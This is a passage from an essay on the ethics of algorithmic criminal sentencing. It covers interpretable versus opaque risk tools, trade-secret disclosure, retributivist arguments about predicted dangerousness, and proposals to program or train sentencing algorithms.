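The example assumes that the open tool is less accurate, but this may often be false when predicting reoffending. Ryberg (2024), in an article on how to assess the performance of sentencing algorithms, quotes the computer scientist David Gunning and colleagues for the usual view that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, gives a reason for this view: researchers developed machine learning mainly to predict new cases well, so people generally expect it to outperform simple linear models. One machine learning method builds a series of decision trees, each concentrating on the errors of the trees before it. A person could follow any single tree but would struggle to follow the combined result. Courts have adopted few models of this kind, and the review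 suggests that their opacity may be one reason.

Researchers had questioned the presumption before. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. A year later Cynthia Rudin, whom Ryberg calls one of the strongest critics of black boxes, wrote that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed one. She argued that firms have commercial reasons to build overly complicated models and that many organisations lack staff who can build interpretable ones. She holds that nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well, but this doesn't settle the example, where the open tool performs slightly worse.

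*Machine learning for violence prediction (2025)*, a more recent systematic review, cites two similar findings. An earlier review found that machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in clinical prediction, and a study of sexual reoffending found that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did no better than logistic regression. The reoffending study is more relevant to sentencing, though it concerns only one type of offence.

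The most detailed recent study of reoffending is from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009, mainly to inform decisions about parole and the conditions of imprisonment. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) worked with specialists in sentence enforcement to write a program that applies the legal definition of reoffending. They used it to classify 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. In 39% of them, the person went back to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime.

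Singh and Castillo then built models that add up whole-number points for facts about the prisoner and predict reoffending if the total reaches a threshold. They did not allow the models to lower the score for an adverse fact or raise it for progress in rehabilitation. They trained the models on prisoners released before 2019 and tested them on everyone released in 2019. The models were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller differences in error rates between groups.

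A model that a lawyer could check by hand can be more accurate than RisCanvi, a tool that prisons have relied on for more than fifteen years. But RisCanvi is itself a logistic regression, so this result doesn't show whether a complex model would have done better. Singh and Castillo's data set was also seventeen times as large as the one used to build RisCanvi, which may account for much of the improvement.

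Rudin's group has also offered a theoretical reason to expect good simple models. For any data set, there is usually a whole collection of models whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. If *L*(*h*) is the share of cases that a model *h* gets wrong and *h*\* is the best model of its type, the set contains every *h* for which

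*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + *ε*

where *ε* is the amount of extra error that the user will tolerate. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on events that no file records, such as whom he meets after release. In data as noisy as this, many different models do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, cites proofs that competitive simple models exist for noisy tabular data. It also presents a method for finding every near-optimal model of one readable kind, a short series of yes-or-no questions arranged so that the people at highest risk tend to get their result after the fewest questions. In tests on hospital data and many public data sets, these models matched or outperformed other interpretable ones. This does not prove that they equal the best black box, and the paper's main example is about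 deaths in intensive care. For a court, the most useful part may be the search method, which gives experts many good models to choose from, so they can reject one that relies on an objectionable fact without starting again.

This evidence makes a large gap in accuracy between open and opaque tools unlikely for the kind of records courts hold, though it cannot rule out a small one like that in the example. Where there is no gap, accuracy and transparency don't conflict, so neither of Ryberg and Petersen's claims is needed.

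### Resolving the conflict without a trade-off

A tool can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow, and the two problems have different remedies. In Petersen's secret-tool case the obstacle is money, so a government could remove it by paying for the development and buying the model outright. The court would then have an open tool that was right about 700 offenders. Taxpayers would pay more, but the court would not have to give up accuracy for transparency.

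Companies may object that transparency requirements would destroy the value of their trade secrets, and Curt Levey and Ryan Hagemann have made a similar argument. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* replies that they overlook the difference between regulating a whole market and setting conditions for what the government buys. A company that dislikes the conditions can still sell to other customers. But if every supplier refused, the court would be back in the situation Petersen describes until it could have its own model built.

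Disclosure can also be partial. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out that companies and public bodies that use algorithms are supposed to act for the public but have their own interests, and may ask for secrecy to hide bad work. They therefore want regulators to treat trade secrecy claims as rebuttable. They would also vary disclosure by audience, so that the public might see the error rates, for example, while only regulators saw the code. If a tool's accuracy differs between social groups, or if its false alarms and misses are out of balance, they think the law should presume that its owner must disclose more. COMPAS would face that presumption, given the error rates ProPublica found for black and white defendants.

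Owners also defend secrecy by warning that people will game an algorithm they understand. Cofone and Strandburg count behaviour as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and gets someone a result he does not deserve. An offender who enters drug treatment to lower his score is not gaming the tool if the treatment makes him less likely to reoffend. He cannot change most of his criminal record anyway.

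These proposals are the best support for the second claim, but they serve some of the offender's purposes better than others. If a regulator checks the code, an offender has more reason to believe that the tool is sound. But he still can't challenge his own score unless his lawyer or an expert acting for him can see the code too.

Disclosure achieves much less when the model is too complex to understand. A common response is to build a second program that explains the first one's output. Rudin rejects this and recommends models that "provide their own explanations", because these explanations are faithful to what the model computes. A second program's explanation might sound reasonable but be wrong about how the model reached the score.

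Testing the model from outside may be more reliable. In *Transparency*, a chapter of her book *Artificial Justice*, Dancy (2023) argues that those who use an algorithm to decide how to treat people must always know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what a person will do, they must also know which facts influence the prediction. They can measure accuracy and the distribution of error statistically, and find out which facts matter by changing the inputs, without understanding the inside of the model. If Dancy is right, a court could sometimes keep the opaque tool's accuracy and still learn what it needs to know.

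Such tests cannot practically try every combination of inputs. RisCanvi uses 43 facts about each prisoner, and even if each fact had only two possible values, there would be almost nine trillion combinations. To examine a single offender's score, a tester could change one fact at a time, which takes 43 trials, or two at a time, which takes 903 more. This would catch most simple influences but could miss effects that depend on several facts together.

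A court could also use the opaque tool only in the offender's favour. Similarly, Singh and Castillo propose that when several equally good models disagree about a person, he should be given the lowest risk level that any of them assigns. They found this effective against arbitrary results. In their data, nearly equally good models agreed much more often than the theoretical minimum, so such disagreements may be fairly rare.

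Their policy, applied to the two tools in the example, gives the last row of the table. The court would treat an offender as high-risk only if both tools flagged him, so everyone it classed as high-risk could examine and challenge the open model. The court would be right about 680 offenders, the same number as with the open tool alone. It would wrongly flag 120 people instead of 130, but it would miss ten more reoffenders, whose victims could reasonably object. An offender whom both tools flagged still could not find out why the opaque one had flagged him, though that is a weaker complaint than being sentenced on a score he cannot examine at all.

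## Predicted crimes, deserved punishment and replacing the judge

A more accurate prediction helps a court to set a sentence only if risk may affect how severely the court punishes. Petersen took up that question in "Predictions, Dangerousness, and Retributivism" (2014), seven years before he wrote about sentencing algorithms. Neither its abstract nor its notes mention algorithms, but the question is the same whatever the source of the prediction. The notes refer to predictions by psychologists, who the American Psychological Association said in 1974 were not competent to predict violent reoffending, and to brain scans that might one day do better.

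Consequentialists have no objection in principle to punishing dangerous offenders more harshly. Most retributivists have opposed it, since it is hard to see how anyone could deserve punishment for something they have not done. Petersen examined retributivist defences of the practice by the British philosopher Antony Duff and the American legal scholar Stephen Morse, and argued that both have several shortcomings.

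### Duff and Morse on dangerous offenders

Duff's argument, from 1998, runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a right that the state presume them harmless, so the state may not detain people merely because it expects them to commit crimes.
2. People who persistently attack others, causing or risking serious harm, display utter and continuing disregard for the community's values.
3. Anyone who displays such disregard deserves to lose the right.
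4. The state may therefore detain persistent and serious violent offenders for longer than their latest crime alone would justify, and it may do this to nobody else.

The third step makes the argument retributivist, because the extra detention depends on what the offender has already done. But "nobody else" follows only if no one else shows the same disregard. Petersen's counterexample is Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011. It was his first violent crime, so he was not a persistent offender, yet he had spent years preparing it. Petersen also points out that persistent offenders tend to be older, and older offenders less dangerous. Some people with long records will therefore pose less risk than some with short ones.

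If Duff dropped the requirement of persistence, a court would have to decide from a single crime whether someone's disregard was "continuing", which is itself partly a prediction. The third step is also open to question. Petersen notes that being entitled to something differs from deserving it, as when a son who has treated his parents terribly still has a right to inherit. Similarly, an offender might lose a right without deserving the detention that follows.

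A risk score does little to support Duff's second step. It may rest partly on unemployment or housing, and neither shows disregard for anyone's values. Even a criminal record is awkward for a retributivist to use. In *Less for Recidivists?*, Petersen argues that retributivists have a reason to punish repeat offenders less harshly than first-time offenders. If he is right, the previous convictions that raise an offender's score also give a retributivist a reason to shorten the sentence. This would affect most defendants, since by Petersen's estimate about 80% of convicted people have a record.

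Morse argued in 1996 that a person who recklessly endangers others deserves punishment for what he is doing now. In his view, a responsible person who is dangerous should have controlled his recklessness, so he deserves to be detained for the danger he poses, whether or not he goes on to hurt anyone. Petersen notes that this has much in common with an argument Davis made in the same year.

This fits some cases, such as a man who keeps drinking although he knows that he becomes violent when drunk. But it doesn't fit risk scores well, because recklessness normally requires awareness of the risk. Someone can score high because he was first arrested young and has no job, without knowing that people like him often reoffend. He also doesn't become more reckless when a new tool predicts his behaviour better than the old one did.

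Morse did not want courts to use such predictions more widely, because he thought this would cause a massive loss of liberty. He later concluded, in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, that the best way to protect liberty is to detain people only for genuine desert or disease, and he accepted that this would make the public somewhat less safe.

Predictions are also often wrong. Petersen quotes a standard retributivist reply, that any human system of punishment will sometimes convict the innocent. But courts try to keep that error rare by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the Broward County data, roughly four in ten of the people whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk did not reoffend within two years, so those ratings fall far short of the standard of proof for a conviction.

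A retributivist could instead let the offender finish the sentence he deserves and then confine him without punishing him. Petersen cites Richard Lippke, who strongly doubts that this is possible in practice because it is hard to see confinement against someone's will as anything but punishment.

### What a better prediction adds

Suppose that some extra months in prison would prevent a crime that the offender would otherwise commit with probability *p*. If the crime would do harm *h* and the extra months do harm *c*, a consequentialist has a reason to add them when

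*p* × *h* > *c*

When a sentence depends partly on how likely the offender is to reoffend, a better tool can change it by estimating that likelihood more accurately. A strict retributivist considers that likelihood irrelevant to the sentence, so improving a tool from 70% to 100% accuracy would give a judge who held this view no reason to add a day.

Some retributivists think a crime can deserve any sentence within a range. Even on their view, a perfectly accurate prediction of reoffending cannot justify a nineteen-month sentence for a burglary that deserves between twelve and eighteen months.

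Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024) go further in *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, arguing that no plausible theory of punishment fits lengthening prison sentences just because the forecast is high. They do see a use for predictions elsewhere, such as in deciding who should get scarce supervision. Petersen's remark that consequentialists have no problem in principle seems to contradict them, but whether it does depends largely on the word "just". The inequality above includes the harms of the crime and of imprisonment as well as the forecast, so a high *p* is never enough by itself.

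### Learning from past sentences

In 2018 the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao proposed a sentence-recommendation algorithm to remedy disparity, meaning different sentences for similar crimes. A four-year study in Nebraska found, for example, that one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases.

Chiao's scheme resembles the Malaysian system, and the judge may likewise depart from the recommendation. She must give reasons for her sentence, which is then added to the data. Chiao expects sentences for similar crimes to cluster more tightly around the same average.

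Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, grants for the sake of argument that this would happen and asks whether it would be an improvement. The usual objection to disparity is that it violates proportionality. But proportionality can't only be about how sentences compare with each other. A court could give every minor thief 25 years, and worse offenders more, and the sentences would still be ranked correctly. A full theory also needs an account of what each crime deserves.

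Many retributivists think that actual sentences are far above that level. Andreas von Hirsch, for example, held that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes. If they are right, Chiao's tool moves sentences towards the wrong level. Some offenders get lighter sentences than they otherwise would and others get heavier ones, and Ryberg sees no clear reason to prefer this result.

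Whether he is right depends on how much wrong each extra month of undeserved punishment adds. Suppose two people commit the same burglary and each deserves six months. Without the tool, one judge imposes six months and another eighteen. With it, both impose the average of twelve months.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in months | 6 and 18 | 12 and 12 |
| Total excess in months | 12 | 12 |
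| Sum of the squared excesses | 144 | 72 |
| Offenders who get what they deserve | 1 | 0 |

If every undeserved month is equally bad, the two outcomes are equally unjust. The tool helps if a large excess is more than proportionally worse than a small one, but it does harm if what matters is how many people the courts punish unjustly.

In a note, Ryberg considers the view that each undeserved day is worse the more over-punished someone already is, and writes that nobody, to his knowledge, has defended it. But Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, reports that on many theories the badness of a wrong sentence is non-linear and rises much more steeply when the sentence is too harsh. If the badness grows faster than the excess punishment, there is a reason to use Chiao's tool even in a system that punishes too much.

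Perhaps equal treatment also matters for its own sake. Ryberg considers three ways of combining it with what each offender deserves:

- If equality always came first, then once a court had given one minor thief 20 years, it should give the next one 20 years too.
- If desert always came first, a tiny move towards the deserved level would justify any amount of disparity.
- If courts have to weigh the two, they need a theory of how to do it, and nobody has one.

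The third option is the only plausible one, and he thinks it would often leave us unable to say whether a tool was an improvement. But in his example, the average sentence becomes slightly more lenient and sentences vary much more. Chiao predicts that the average would stay the same and sentences would vary less. In that case we don't need exact weights, because if the outcomes are equally good in terms of desert, anyone who gives equality any weight should prefer the tool.

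One could also defend uniform sentences by their consequences, since visible disparity may undermine confidence in the courts. Ryberg replies that people may not notice disparity unless it follows a pattern, such as harsher sentences for a minority. A consequentialist may even want different sentences for two equally blameworthy offenders if one is more dangerous or would suffer more in prison.

To train the program on the sentences that past offenders should have received, someone would first have to work out the right sentence for a great many cases. With too few cases, the program might group professional bank robbers with purse snatchers. Even if judges did this work, no country with a large gap between theory and practice would accept the recommendations, because they would be so far from the legislature's framework. Ryberg calls this the dilemma of AI-based sentencing, since a system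 trained on actual sentences is workable but may not improve anything, while one trained on ideal sentences would be ethically sound but unusable.

A legislature that partly agreed with the retributivists could compromise by having developers cut every past prison sentence by a tenth before training an algorithm on them. The recommendations would still be far from ideal, but closer to it, and they might be politically acceptable.

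### Testing an algorithm against a judge

In 2024 Ryberg asked how to tell whether an algorithm performs better than people, and rejected the two most obvious tests. Accuracy, the obvious test for risk assessment, fails because some errors are worse than others, as with the open and opaque tools. Ryberg adds that how bad a false alarm is depends partly on whether it raises the sentence above what the offender deserves.

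Testing a sentencing algorithm in the obvious way, by comparing its sentences with those judges would impose, can count a correct sentence as an error. Ryberg imagines a judge who imposes eight months because of a bias and would otherwise have imposed six. An algorithm that chose six months would fail the test even though its sentence was correct.

Petersen's own criterion is that an algorithm does better if its sentences are preferable according to our best ethical theories of punishment. This is hard to apply because philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and most theories give little guidance on how severe particular sentences should be. Some retributivists rank crimes by seriousness and punishments by severity, then pair the most serious crime with the harshest punishment and the least serious with the mildest. But that doesn't settle how severe the harshest punishment should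 be, and critics have raised other objections.

Ryberg accepts that we can reject absurd algorithms, such as one that imposed a life sentence in every tenth theft case. But he concludes in *Punishment and artificial intelligence* that we otherwise largely lack the ethical resources to compare algorithms with judges in this respect. He fears that governments will then decide on arbitrary grounds. The problem remains if the algorithm only advises, because somebody still has to judge whether its advice improves sentences. It also affects tools already in use, since nobody can evaluate their results without a standard.

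This seems right about most close comparisons, but Ryberg's own example shows that some don't require a complete theory. We know that six months is better than eight in that case because the judge would have chosen six without the bias. If researchers found that judges impose longer sentences for some plainly irrelevant reason, an algorithm that removed only that effect would be an improvement under almost any theory. Where the comparison really is impossible, that is no more a reason to keep the judge than to replace her, so a defender of judges needs another reason, such as the risk of changing a system that people already accept.

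The same problem lies behind Chiao's disagreement with van Wingerden and Plesničar's *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* over whether to compare machines with existing courts or with an ideal. Chiao is right that if a country rejects the algorithm, it keeps the judges it has. But the country still needs a way to rank the two. In the burglary example, everyone can agree that judges impose six and eighteen months, but they can't say whether two sentences of twelve months would be better without some view of what burglars deserve.

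Van Wingerden and Plesničar propose legitimacy as the measure for comparing judges and machines. They examine how far each can make sentencing decisions that deserve acceptance (normative legitimacy) and that people do accept (empirical legitimacy). A theory of exactly how much to punish would not settle the matter for them, because an algorithm might choose the deserved sentence every time and still fall short if defendants or the public refused to accept a machine's decision.

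### Programming a theory of punishment

Thomsen, who was a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights when he wrote his chapter, agrees that training on past sentences is a dead end. At best, he thinks, it would reproduce the present injustice more consistently. But he does not conclude that automated sentencing is hopeless, because programmers could write the rules by hand from a theory of just sentencing. He has in mind a program whose output ordinarily is the sentence, and his argument can be condensed into three steps:

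1. A properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. We have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest.
3. All else being equal, we therefore ought to use such a program.

Petersen supports the first step by pointing out that people are bad at weighing many factors at once. They rely on mental shortcuts and rationalise the answer afterwards. He argues that a well-designed program need not do worse on privacy, transparency or bias than a judge who applies the same theory. That judge would need the same data, and any complexity in the theory or unequal effect on different groups would also be present in her sentences.

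A program can weigh only the facts that someone enters, however, and no form covers everything about a case. Thomsen replies that most facts are irrelevant, and that the theory determines which ones matter. If the theory gives weight to mitigating circumstances, a judge can decide whether there are any and enter the answer. Prosecutors would still choose the charge. Thomsen's reply is a good answer to the claim that a program could never take account of individual cases, but it weakens the promise of uniformity. Two judges who disagree about whether a defendant's troubled childhood is mitigating will enter different answers, and the program will give different sentences for the same crime.

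The first step also assumes that somebody knows what the just sentence is. Thomsen accepts that nobody can be confident which theory is true, and suggests combining them according to how probable each one is. In his illustration, three theories have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25% and recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is about 101 days:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 = 101.25

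He warns that this simple method, which gives 101 days, assumes that every theory counts an error as bad in direct proportion to its size. But that assumption leads to a sentence of 135 days. Between 30 and 135 days, each extra day moves the sentence closer to what theories with a combined probability of 55% recommend, and further from what a theory with a probability of 45% recommends. The average is the best choice only if the badness of an error grows with the square of its size. If a day too many is twice as bad as a day too few, the best sentence is 30 days.

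So the same three theories, held with the same confidence, can support anything from one month to more than four. Someone would have to decide how bad each kind of error is before writing the program. Thomsen acknowledges that different assumptions could give very different results and that building a real model would take a huge effort. His method helps describe the gap that Ryberg complains of without filling it.

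### Efficient tools in unjust systems

Thomsen thinks the greatest danger of automated sentencing is penal populism, in which politicians appeal to the public's uninformed wish for harsher punishment. He believes this has driven sentences up for decades in some societies, while judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. A government under the same pressure would write harsher sentences into the program, with no judge to moderate them. He therefore concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that we may well have a duty not to try it.

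Petersen and his co-authors make a similar argument about doping. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, whether it is wrong to use AI to make anti-doping policy more effective depends on whether the World Anti-Doping Agency's system is already wrong. If athletes should not be penalized for doping at all, a program that catches more of them causes more injustice.

Thomsen's argument is closer to the doping argument than Ryberg's is. Thomsen expects automation to increase the total amount of undeserved punishment, as better detection would in sport. In Ryberg's example, the tool may only distribute undeserved punishment differently without changing the total, so he concludes only that the change is not clearly an improvement. A tool that let an overly harsh court sentence more people in less time would fit the doping argument better.

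The danger also depends on how judges would sentence without the program. In one of the Malaysian cases, the system proposed ten months and the magistrate imposed twelve. One case is weak evidence, but where judges are often harsher than the program, automation would reduce punishment. Legislatures can already bind judges by passing mandatory sentences. Thomsen's worry therefore counts against automation only to the extent that automation removes discretion judges would otherwise have kept, and a program that only advises judges leaves that discretion in place.

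The forthcoming *Punished by Algorithm* will also discuss the "input problem" and whether AI could improve sentencing in imperfect penal systems. A bookseller's listing describes it as the first single-authored book on the ethics of AI in sentencing but does not name the author. Its topics closely match Ryberg's, but that does not prove he wrote it. The book will also discuss the case for a national AI Sentencing Commission to oversee these tools. Such a commission might reduce the danger Thomsen describes if it, rather than the government of the day, controlled how severe the program's sentences were.
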